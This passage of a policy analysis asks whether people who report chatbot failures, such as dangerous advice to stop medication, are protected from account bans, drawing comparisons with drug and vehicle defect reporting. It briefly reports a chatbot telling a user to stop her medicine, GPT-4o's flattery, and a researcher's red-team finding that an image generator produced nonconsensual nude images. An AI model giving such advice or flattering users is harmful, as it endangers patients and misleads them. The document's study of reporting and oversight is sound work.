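The U.S. *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* voids any term in a form contract that prohibits or restricts a customer's review, or that imposes "a penalty or fee" for one. A form contract has standard terms that the customer has no real chance to negotiate. Ifrah Law includes website terms of use in this category, while ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* says only that the Act may cover them. The company must also use the contract in selling or leasing goods or services.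 A paid subscription meets this condition, but a free account may not.

It is less clear whether a private report to the provider counts as a review. The Act protects any "review, performance assessment of, or other similar analysis of" a company's goods, services or conduct, and it doesn't require the customer to publish anything. An account of what the chatbot told Nora and what happened next would fit those words. But Congress was mainly worried about public reviews, and a court might read the definition with that in mind. Nora would have a stronger case if she posted her story online, though she is probably very reluctant to do that.

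Congress also left "penalty" undefined. Ifrah Law gives the example of withholding a security deposit, which suggests a financial penalty. Kelley Drye's *Don't Like Negative Reviews* takes the broader view that a website's terms may not cite "a consequence" for posting a review. Losing a paid account with years of conversations in it is a penalty in the ordinary sense, and since the Act lists penalties separately from fees, the term presumably covers more than charges. A provider would answer that it is only declining to do business with someone, as companies generally may.

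The bigger problem for Nora is that the Act voids contract terms but doesn't directly prohibit retaliation. A clause allowing the provider to close the account of anyone who criticises it would probably be void. But a provider doesn't need such a clause if its terms already let it end a subscription for any reason. Nora would have to persuade a court that using this general power in response to her review was an illegal penalty. Anthropic's clause on "reputational harms" would be easier to challenge, at least if Anthropic tried to apply it to a published review.

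The Act also has exceptions. A company may forbid customers to submit content that is clearly false or misleading, so a narrow rule against made-up reports could still be valid. The company may also protect its trade secrets, which might matter to someone who publishes a model's hidden reasoning.

Nora couldn't sue under the Act herself. NADA, the trade association for US car dealers, says in a member guide that only the FTC and state officials can enforce it. According to the FTC, a company can be liable for an illegal clause even if it never uses the clause against anyone. JD Supra describes two FTC cases. One company's holiday rental contract demanded $250,000 from guests who broke its rules, including a ban on reviews below five stars. The other barred apartment applicants from disparaging it. Both cases were about what the contracts contained, so they don't show how the FTC would treat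 an account ban under an ordinary termination clause. Nora could still argue in her dispute with the provider that it had relied on a void term.

None of this helps her if the provider banned her for her messages about self-harm rather than for her review of the conversation.

### Reasons and appeals in the EU

If Nora lived in Dublin, she could turn to the Digital Services Act, which imposes more duties on some kinds of online service than on others. Its broadest category is intermediary services, which transmit or store information for their users. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public, as a social network does. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, sets these rules:

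| Rule | Services bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | All intermediary services | Enforce content restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately |
| Article 17 | All hosting services | Give a banned user specific reasons |
| Article 20 | Online platforms only | Offer a free complaints process for at least six months, with decisions not left entirely to software |
| Article 21 | Online platforms only | Engage in good faith with an outside dispute body the user chooses |
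| Article 23 | Online platforms only | After a warning, stop processing complaints for a time from people who often file manifestly unfounded ones |

The platform rules exempt small companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to benefit.

Article 17 would require the provider to tell Nora, by the day the ban takes effect, the facts it relied on, the term it says she broke and why, whether it used software to reach the decision, and how she can challenge it. One banned OpenAI user described a vague email about activity the company's policies did not permit. Such an email would probably not meet this requirement. The duty would also make retaliation harder to hide. A provider that banned Nora for complaining would have to admit it or invent another reason, which she could check against her screenshot.

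Article 17 covers only bans for information that the user provided. That includes a ban for a user's messages about self-harm, but arguably not one for the chatbot's reply, since the user didn't write it. The article doesn't cover a ban for a failed identity check.

OpenAI's European terms require the company to be reasonable when it decides whether a user has broken a rule, but not when it chooses the penalty. Article 14 fills that gap. A permanent ban for one ambiguous message might be disproportionate even if the message did break a rule.

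Article 23 is more lenient than OpenAI's rule against "manifestly unfounded" reports. Before a platform stops processing someone's complaints, it must consider how many they sent, what share were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended. The article doesn't require anyone to lose an account over an unfounded report.

### How the EU classifies ChatGPT

In its press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to 30 September 2026. By January 2027 the company must meet extra duties, including assessing the risks its service poses to users' mental well-being.

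The designation doesn't give Nora the right to a complaints process or an outside review, because those rules apply to platforms. Reddit became a very large online platform on the same day. If Nora told her story there and Reddit suspended her for it, she would have both rights against Reddit but might have neither against OpenAI.

It may not cover her conversation either. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision rests on ChatGPT's search function and that the status of the chat function is still open. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. However, they see an argument that OpenAI must include the chat function in its risk assessment as a related system. The designation also lets approved researchers request data on such risks, which could perhaps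 include data on how OpenAI treats users who write about self-harm.

Calling ChatGPT a platform would have given Nora a right of appeal, but it might also have made it harder to hold OpenAI responsible for the advice. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the law shields platforms from liability for content their users upload. Treating a chatbot the same way would imply that its answers are somebody else's content.

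Legal scholars disagree about whether ChatGPT is also a hosting service, which would entitle Nora to a statement of reasons. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is, because users provide prompts and expect ChatGPT to store them. They think private chats don't make it a platform, because the public can't see them, but the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build and publish do. They acknowledge that other scholars reject the hosting label because the model, not the user, produces the text. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, Nora could demand reasons but couldn't take a dispute about her private chat to an outside body.

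In its EU report for 2025, which covers ChatGPT, OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it doesn't specify which ones. A banned European user loses nothing by citing Articles 17 and 20 in an appeal and asking OpenAI to explain why if it thinks they don't apply.

The same question applies to other chatbots. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits outside dispute settlement to Google services that count as platforms. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers were "well below" 45 million in the six months to 31 October 2025, so the extra duties for very large services don't apply to it. It must still give reasons for bans if Claude is a hosting service.

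### What happens when users contest decisions

Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through social media platforms' own complaints systems, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. By comparison, Anthropic reversed about 10% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026.

The two rates aren't really comparable. The 165 million decisions come mostly from social media and include decisions to remove a post or show it to fewer people, which a platform can undo at little risk. Pingen gives no separate rate for suspended accounts. Neither the 30% nor Anthropic's figure is an error rate for all decisions.

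Outside review has worked much less well for suspensions. Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I dispute a platform decision?* records that the Irish regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe to handle disputes over social media platforms' terms. The body covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 5,000 suspension disputes it could consider. To judge a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last piece of content that allegedly broke the rules. It received that content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases, under 3%, and overturned about 35% of those suspensions.

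In the other cases, platforms sometimes claimed they couldn't find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. When a platform sends nothing useful within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. But its decisions aren't binding, and it lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry them out. Many users have therefore won by default without anyone looking at what they posted, and some may still be locked out of their accounts.

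A similar body for chatbots would have the same difficulty, because the provider would hold the conversation, though Nora could at least send her screenshot. She might have a reasonable chance if a reviewer saw the whole exchange. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 18 cases in which platforms had removed posts under their rules on suicide and self-harm, and disagreed with the platform in 10. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that moderators find this subject hard to judge.

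### Unfair contract terms

EU consumers can also challenge the contract terms behind a ban, and this argument doesn't depend on how ChatGPT is classified. Under a 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes one that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds for doing so.

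If the provider had closed Nora's account overnight for complaining, she could argue that a complaint is not a serious ground. Her argument would be weaker if the provider sincerely believed she was promoting self-harm, since safety is a good reason to act quickly. The directive also requires terms to be in plain language and resolves doubts about their meaning in the consumer's favour, which should lead a court to read OpenAI's ban on "manifestly unfounded submissions" narrowly.

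Nora could also rely on the contract. OpenAI promises in its European terms to provide its services with reasonable skill and care. It also tells UK residents that they may have a claim for breach of contract if it breaks the terms by acting against their account. A ban based on a careless reading of her messages might break the promise of skill and care. She would still have to bring the case, and few people will go to court over a chatbot subscription. The terms offer EEA consumers a cheaper route through the European Commission's online dispute platform, but the Commission closed that platform in July 2025.

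Consumer organisations may be better placed to use this law. They can challenge an unfair term in court without waiting for a provider to ban somebody under it, and a ruling could lead the provider to change its terms for everyone.

### Getting a copy of the conversation

Data protection law is more useful than any of the rules on bans for someone who mainly wants the evidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a free first copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not they still have an account. The company normally has a month to reply, and can take up to two more months for complex requests.

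Nora's messages are clearly personal data. The chatbot's advice should be too, because it concerns her and her health. She wouldn't have to justify the request. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a patient who suspected his dentist of mistakes was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records without giving a reason.

This right covers only what the provider still holds, so Nora should ask quickly. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim, and she could make both requests in the same message. The provider may remove information about other people and ask for proof of identity, which is harder to give when she can't log in. Even a complete copy of her data might not show which version of the model she was using.

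The United States has no general federal equivalent, but California's privacy law gives residents a similar right. Large companies must normally answer within 45 days, or 90 if they need an extension. The same law forbids businesses to deny people service for using their privacy rights. A provider that banned a Californian for requesting her transcript would therefore probably be breaking the law, but this rule wouldn't protect her if she were banned for reporting what the transcript contained. The rule still shows that lawmakers can protect ordinary customers from retaliation and that businesses can operate under such protections.

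### Whistleblower laws

Laws that protect people who report wrongdoing at AI companies mostly cover workers. SB 53, the California law whose public reporting channel Nora could use, forbids large AI developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the law. It would cover an engineer in that role who warned about stolen model weights, but it doesn't cover customers, however serious their reports.

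In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants, and it can protect relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. But the person must have learned of the breach in a work-related context. A nurse who came across dangerous advice while using a chatbot at a hospital might qualify, but Nora wouldn't, because she was at home asking about her own medicine.

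Nora would gain a lot if she did qualify. Under the directive, once a whistleblower shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. Without that protection, Nora would have to prove retaliation with little more than the dates of her complaint and her ban.

It makes some sense to protect workers more strongly than customers, since workers usually know more and have more to lose. Millions of customers could also claim protection by complaining just before an expected ban, which employees are less able to do.

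Newer AI laws haven't closed the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors but not users. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does cover users. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for preventing self-harm content that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Nora might have a claim if her chatbot counts as a companion, which is debatable for a general-purpose assistant. But the law doesn't restrict the company's power to close her account, and no AI law passed in 2026 seems to restrict that power when a customer reports a failure.

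### People who test systems on purpose

A provider or prosecutor might also treat deliberate testing as hacking. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people don't violate it by using access they legitimately have for an improper purpose. This should protect a customer who breaks a usage policy while typing prompts into their own account. A banned tester who returns under a new account is in a weaker position, since the provider has withdrawn its permission.

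In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It covers testing for security flaws, which may not include checking whether a chatbot tells patients to stop their medicine.

Another worry is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, Boucher describes finding that an image generator would produce nude images of people without their consent. The company offered no private way to report the flaw, so Boucher published it. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it, and the company immediately suspended Boucher's account without an explanation or an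 appeal. A second journalist found the flaw was still there.

Boucher wanted to check whether the company had fixed the problem, but feared that opening a second account would count as bypassing a technical control. Boucher also wrote that publication would not have gone ahead if the legal risk had been clear at the time. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, but Boucher is a professional researcher and wrote the statement to support a change in the law.

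That change was an exemption for people who test AI systems for problems such as bias and harmful content. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because many of the researchers' difficulties came from the providers' control over their own services, not from section 1201. The office had a point. An exemption would have let Boucher retest the generator with less fear of a lawsuit, but the company could still have closed the new account the same day. Researchers can try again in the next round of exemptions, due in 2027.

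## How drug side effects are reported

Nora ended up in hospital after following the chatbot's advice to stop taking her medicine. If the medicine itself had put her there, she could have reported it to a government agency as soon as she got home. She wouldn't have needed an account with the manufacturer or proof that the medicine was to blame. Regulators in the United States and the UK have collected reports of suspected side effects since the 1960s.

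Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval. Regulators need it because clinical trials are too small to find rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 patients has about a one in four chance of including even one case. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will suffer liver failure, but each of their doctors may see only one case and attribute it to something else.

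### From a suspicion to a warning

Americans can report a side effect to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its MedWatch programme. People in the UK use the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The Government Digital Service's *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014) states that anyone can report, and the MHRA's *#MedSafetyWeek* (2026) page says that people can submit a Yellow Card without an account.

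The MHRA (2026) tells the public that they can report a suspected side effect without proving that the product caused it. Under international standards, a report is valid once it has a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event. The patient must be a real person, but an age or a set of initials can be enough to show that. Nora could meet the equivalent standard for her chatbot with one screenshot, but that would not be enough for a flaw report.

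A patient can also complain to the manufacturer. The FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* explains that manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In the US, they have 15 calendar days to do this if the event is serious and the drug's label doesn't already mention it. They send the rest in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. In the UK, manufacturers have 15 days for serious reactions and 90 for others.

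According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the international guideline on these reports also sets a 15-day limit for urgent ones. Its newest version covers companies that monitor what users write about their products on social media. The FDA adopted that version in March 2026 as *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026).

A drug company therefore can't withhold a serious complaint just because it finds the complaint unconvincing or embarrassing. Mistral's ban on reporting incidents to AI regulators had almost the opposite effect.

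The regulator then enters the report in a database and looks for signals. A signal is evidence that a drug may cause a problem nobody had linked to it, or may cause a known problem more often than expected. Reviewers read the individual cases to check whether the problem began after the patient started the drug, whether it went away when the patient stopped, and whether an illness or another drug could explain it. They may also ask for a new study. The FDA keeps a public list of *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* that it has found in the reports it receives.

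If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator can have the label changed or the drug taken off the market. The FDA gives the example of the painkiller bromfenac, which left the US market in 1998, months after its approval, because of reports of severe and often fatal liver injuries. The FDA received only four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic linezolid in 2000, and the label now tells doctors to monitor for it. A single report of a paralysed patient led to a label change for a product used to stop bleeding during surgery.

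These cases were unusually clear. The FDA points out that a link is easiest to see when the event is very uncommon and follows soon after the first dose. Nora's hospital stay is much harder to link to the chatbot because people with bipolar disorder are sometimes admitted to hospital anyway. But a report about a chatbot, unlike one about a drug, can include a written record of what the product did. Nora's screenshot shows the chatbot telling her to stop her medicine.

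### The two systems in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which will replace seven databases for drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. The old databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report. The FDA now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, without information that identifies patients.

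The FDA promised that AEMS would cover all its products by the end of May, but in July its website still described the system as in progress. The agency also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions. Since 1 October 2026, drug companies have had to send their reports in a new standard electronic format.

| | United States | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Recent volume | About 2.1 million drug reports received in 2025 | More than 101,000 drug reaction reports assessed in 2024–25 |
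| Reports from the public | 48% of all reports in the database | The largest group of contributors |
| Company deadline for serious events | 15 days if the label doesn't mention them | 15 days |
| Publication | In real time | About a month after a report arrives |

The US figures come from *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026). Lakhan downloaded the data on the day AEMS opened, when the 2025 total was still incomplete. The US and UK volumes aren't directly comparable, because almost a third of the reports in the US database come from abroad. The UK volume comes from the MHRA's impact report for 2024–25. The agency processed every report of a death within 72 hours that year, and in September 2026 it processed 97% of first reports within a day.

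Both regulators know who most of their reporters are, but they don't publish names. The FDA's form also lets people keep their name from the manufacturer. The MHRA publishes a profile of each medicine that lists every suspected reaction reported to it. Anyone can read these profiles, whereas Gizmodo had to ask the FTC for the complaints it had received about ChatGPT.

### What patients' reports add

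For decades regulators relied mainly on doctors to report side effects, since doctors can make a diagnosis and check a patient's records. Patients now send a large share of the reports. The Yellow Card scheme has collected more than 1.3 million reports since 1963, and the MHRA says the public are its largest contributors. In the year to November 2025, Yellow Card reports informed advice on weight-loss medicines and inflammation of the pancreas, and led to a recall of a mislabelled batch of paracetamol.

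The US figure of 48% needs careful interpretation because many consumers report to the manufacturer, which then passes the report on. Lakhan also notes that the AEMS dashboard counts companies' own submissions as reports from health professionals, which inflates the professionals' share.

Patients' own reports matter most when doctors don't see a problem or don't ask about it. SSRIs, a type of antidepressant, can cause sexual problems. *Antidepressant‐induced sexual dysfunction*, a review in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, cites research in which 14% of patients mentioned such problems without prompting, but 58% did when doctors asked them directly. Some of the 58% may have had the problem before they took the drug, but many patients apparently didn't mention it until they were asked.

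In a response to a freedom of information request, the MHRA counted 1,762 reports of sexual dysfunction linked to SSRIs. In 389 of them, the problem continued after the patient stopped taking the drug. Members of the public had sent 501 of the reports (28%) directly. All 501 people had given contact details, so the MHRA expected that each had received an acknowledgement. By contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate received no acknowledgement for most of its 20 reports to OpenAI.

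The MHRA (2026) announced clearer warnings for antidepressants in October. Leaflets will have a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts, and some will include the term "Post SSRI Sexual Dysfunction" for symptoms that continue after treatment. The agency reviewed the leaflets because patients and families had raised concerns about them, but it doesn't say how much the Yellow Cards contributed. The change is therefore evidence that regulators listen to patients, but weaker evidence that any particular report made the difference. It was also slow to come, since doctors have prescribed SSRIs for more than 30 years.

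Patients who report side effects may not know the medical name for what happened, and may leave out another drug they took or an earlier illness. But reports from other sources often lack details too, and 38.5% of all reports in the US database don't give the patient's age. Regulators accept incomplete reports because several of them can still point to the same problem.

### How many reactions go unreported

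Most side effects are never reported to the regulator. The best-known estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study used an intensive method to find reactions, such as following patients closely, and the review calculated what share of those reactions was missing from the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

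People report serious reactions somewhat more often than other reactions, but most still go unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%. In five studies in general practice, it was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was still 95% for serious reactions.

The often-quoted figure of 94% is the median of widely varying results from studies that used different methods. Other figures also vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions, and among 80 patients with severe allergic reactions the figure was 47.5%. The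 Australian results suggest that hospitals can do far better than the median, though a centre that studies its own reporting is probably more careful than most.

In the liver failure example, 94% under-reporting would leave the regulator with six reports out of 100 cases. It would have 18 at 82% and two at 98%. Six reports of an otherwise almost unheard-of condition might well be enough for the regulator to notice a problem, as the linezolid case suggests, but six reports of headaches would go unnoticed among thousands of others.

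Patients don't risk an account ban when they report a side effect through the Yellow Card scheme, yet most side effects still go unreported. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between under-reporting and what professionals know and think about the reporting system. So even if users were guaranteed not to be banned, most AI failures would probably still go unreported. This fits the earlier conclusion that fear is probably not the main obstacle for ordinary users. The comparison is loose, though, because most of the drug studies concern doctors rather than patients.

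### How a signal appears in the numbers

A regulator usually doesn't know how many people took a drug, so it can't calculate what share of them had a reaction. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) gets around this by using only the reports. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = (reports of the reaction for this drug ÷ all reports for this drug) ÷ (reports of the reaction for other drugs ÷ all reports for other drugs)

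Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and 10,000 reports about other drugs, 100 of which mention it. The shares are 10% and 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. Liver failure makes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of the others. That is a good reason to read the 20 cases, but it doesn't mean that the drug is ten times as dangerous.

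The ratio responds very differently to different kinds of missing reports:

| What happens to the reports | This drug | Other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrive | 20 of 200 | 100 of 10,000 | 10 |
| Half of this drug's reports vanish at random | 10 of 100 | 100 of 10,000 | 10 |
| Only this drug's liver failure reports fall, from 20 to 4 | 4 of 184 | 100 of 10,000 | 2.2 |
| Liver failure reports fall by 80% for every drug | 4 of 184 | 20 of 9,920 | 10.8 |

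If half of the drug's reports are lost at random, the number of liver failure reports also falls by about half, so their share stays at about 10%. This is why the method can work even when most reactions go unreported. However, if 90% of the drug's reports were lost, the PRR would still be about 10 but would be based on only two reports of liver failure out of 20. A common rule of thumb requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a statistical test to rule out chance.

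When only the liver failure reports are missing, the total number of reports barely changes, so the drug looks safer. A PRR of 2.2 is just above the usual threshold, but four reports are too few to be convincing. If the drug were no different from the others, one would expect about two, and chance alone would produce four or more about one time in nine. A busy reviewer might reasonably move on to another drug.

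Selective non-reporting can therefore hide a signal that would still be detectable after a much larger random loss of reports. In the example, the random loss in the second row removes 100 reports, and the selective loss in the third removes only 16.

### What this means for bans

In an AI version of this example, the drug is one provider's chatbot, and liver failure is dangerous advice to people who mention self-harm. If the provider bans users at random, perhaps because of a software bug, it loses reports of every kind in similar proportions, so the PRR hardly changes. If it mainly bans people who discuss self-harm, it loses the reports that would have revealed the problem.

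A large share of reports would have to be lost to hide a signal this strong. The faulty classifier in the earlier illustration flagged one in 20 innocent users who discussed self-harm. If the provider banned all the flagged users and none of them reported, the 20 reports would fall to 19 and the PRR to about 9.5. If fear of a ban also deterred a fifth of the people with something to report, as in another earlier illustration, about 15 reports would remain and the PRR would be about 7.7, which a regulator would still notice.

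The loss could be much more serious in two cases. First, OpenAI's systems can flag a chatbot's reply as well as the user's message, so a provider whose software reacts to dangerous advice might ban mainly the people who received it, rather than a random twentieth of those who mentioned self-harm. Second, selective silence can hide a weaker signal more easily. If only five of the 200 reports concerned dangerous advice, the PRR would be 2.5, and losing one report would lower it to 2.

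The last row of the table adds a complication. If every provider banned the same kinds of users at the same rate, there would be fewer reports about every chatbot, but a high PRR for one of them would stay high. The missing reports distort a comparison between providers only when some providers are stricter than others. But if all chatbots gave the same bad advice equally often, none would stand out, and the PRR would not help. Someone would have to notice the total number of reports, which the bans would have reduced.

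Embarrassment can reduce reporting even without bans. If patients reported sexual problems to the regulator only as often as they mentioned them to doctors unprompted, in 14 of every 58 cases, the regulator would receive about five reports instead of 20. Nobody knows how much bans affect reporting at any AI company, but providers could help outsiders estimate this by publishing how many accounts they close over each subject.

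### What the counts cannot show

The FDA warns users of AEMS that reports are unverified, often incomplete and sometimes duplicated, and that they can't show how common a reaction is. The MHRA gives the same warning about Yellow Cards. Duplicates can occur because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same event. If ten of the 20 liver failure reports were duplicates, removing them would lower the PRR from 10 to 5.3. AI reports would probably include duplicates too, since people often post the same complaint on several sites.

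Publicity can distort the figures in either direction. News of a possible side effect prompts more people to report it, including some who would otherwise have blamed something else. Lawsuits have a similar effect. The heartburn drug Zantac has 356,186 reports, which puts it among the ten most reported products in Lakhan's list. In 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw Zantac's active ingredient because of possible contamination, and tens of thousands of people sued, so the lawsuits probably account for some of the reports.

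A surge of reports about one problem can also hide another. If a newspaper story about rashes prompted 800 extra reports for the drug in the example, liver failure would make up 20 of 1,000 reports and its PRR would drop from 10 to 2. Similarly, if a chatbot became notorious for flattery, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, thousands of complaints about its tone could make a small number of reports about medicines look unremarkable.

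A rise in reports doesn't prove that products are becoming more dangerous. US drug reports almost doubled between 2014 and 2022, from 1.2 million to 2.36 million, and Lakhan attributes this to factors such as wider use of drugs, stricter duties on manufacturers and greater awareness. An AI provider that made reporting easier would also receive more reports, and might look worse than a competitor that hid its form. Anyone who published such figures would need to explain this, or providers would have a reason to discourage reports.

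### How chatbots differ from medicines

The MHRA accepts Yellow Cards about AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that analyses scans. In November 2026 its chief safety officer said that reporting rates for devices were low and encouraged health professionals to report problems with AI-enabled ones. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't. Nora could send a Yellow Card about her medicine, but the scheme probably wouldn't cover the chatbot that told her to stop taking it.

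The method would be harder to apply to chatbots than to drugs. A drug keeps the same formula for years, and its packet carries a batch number. OpenAI began to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, well before a Yellow Card sent on the first day would have appeared in the MHRA's public profiles. Twenty reports about "ChatGPT" over six months might concern several versions, only one of which had the fault. Even users of the same version can get different answers because of personalisation.

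Reviewers also need to recognise when different reports describe the same problem. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, but even that has gaps. The MHRA told a member of the public that the dictionary didn't include the term "post-SSRI sexual dysfunction", so people had to report the individual symptoms. There is no equally established dictionary for AI failures. One person might describe Nora's case as bad medical advice, another as a failure to respond to suicidal thoughts, and a third as flattery. Reports split across these three headings might not produce a signal under any of them.

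AI companies could measure failures more directly than drug regulators can measure side effects. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) estimated under-reporting for two eye medicines by comparing reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. It used sales figures because nobody records every dose that patients take. A chatbot provider normally has the conversations, so it could count how many people asked about stopping a medicine, check a sample of the answers and calculate a failure rate without waiting for complaints. Outsiders can't do this unless the provider shares the data, and checking the sample would mean reading private conversations.

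That control over the records is also the most important difference for someone deciding whether to report. A drug manufacturer can't cancel a patient's prescription or take back the packet because the patient complained, and the doctor and pharmacist have their own records of what the patient took. A chatbot provider can close the account of a user who complains, and the user may then lose the conversation that supports the complaint.

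## How vehicle defects are reported

Carmakers have more control over a product after selling it than drug companies do. Many can change a car's software remotely, and Tesla can switch off a driver-assistance feature, much as a chatbot provider can close an account. But American drivers can report a defect without the maker's help, by complaining to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. Complaints don't always work. In its best-known failure, NHTSA received them for more than ten years without finding the defect.

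### From a complaint to a recall

A driver describes the problem in a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, online or by telephone. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that the person complaining doesn't have to own the car, give a name or let the agency share the complaint with the manufacturer. NHTSA removes personal details and posts the complaints on a website that anyone can search by model. In one reply to a complainant, NHTSA explained when a manufacturer must fix a car and gave a telephone number for further questions.

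According to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*, the agency received 76,304 complaints from April 2025 to March 2026 and opened 38 investigations, about one for every 2,000 complaints. There were 1,008 new recalls in the same period, covering almost 40 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Most recalls therefore begin without a formal investigation. Manufacturers find the defect themselves or agree to act after informal talks with the agency.

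Staff set aside complaints that don't concern a safety defect, such as those about seat upholstery or the state of the road. They look for similar incidents among the rest, then set priorities using a matrix of how severe the harm could be and how often the problem occurs. In NHTSA's generic example, a fault that can kill without warning the driver gets the highest priority even at the second-lowest of five frequency levels, while one that causes only minor injuries never does, however common it is. If a regulator judged chatbots this way, it would need few reports like Nora's to make the problem a high priority, since advice to stop a medicine can do serious harm and nothing warns the user that it is wrong.

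An investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for technical documents and for the complaints and claims it has received. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for example, the agency questioned Tesla about allegations that cars using its Full Self-Driving software had broken traffic laws. If the answers aren't enough, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, in which it can test vehicles and ask rival manufacturers for comparison data. It can then request a recall and, if the manufacturer refuses, order one.

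A manufacturer that knows, or should know, of a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must notify owners within 60 days of that report and offer a free remedy. A complaint doesn't oblige the agency to investigate, but anyone can formally petition for an investigation. NHTSA must decide on a petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act gives no comparable right to people who complain about a chatbot.

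### What manufacturers must report

Many drivers complain to the dealer or the manufacturer and never contact NHTSA. The TREAD Act of 2000, which Congress passed after a series of deaths involving Firestone tyres, lets the agency learn about some of those complaints by requiring manufacturers to send it "early warning" data every quarter. Larger manufacturers must report each claim or notice of a death or injury that someone blames on a defect, and supply copies of some technical reports from the field. For ordinary customer complaints, warranty claims and property damage, they send only totals, sorted by the vehicle part involved.

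A driver's complaint made only to the manufacturer can therefore still count toward a total that the regulator sees. No similar rule would have required a chatbot provider to count Nora's complaint and report the total.

The totals have been less useful than Congress presumably hoped. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found that manufacturers had to sort incidents into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A faulty air bag part inside a seat could count as an air bag, seat or electrical problem. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" by writing phrases such as "strange odor".

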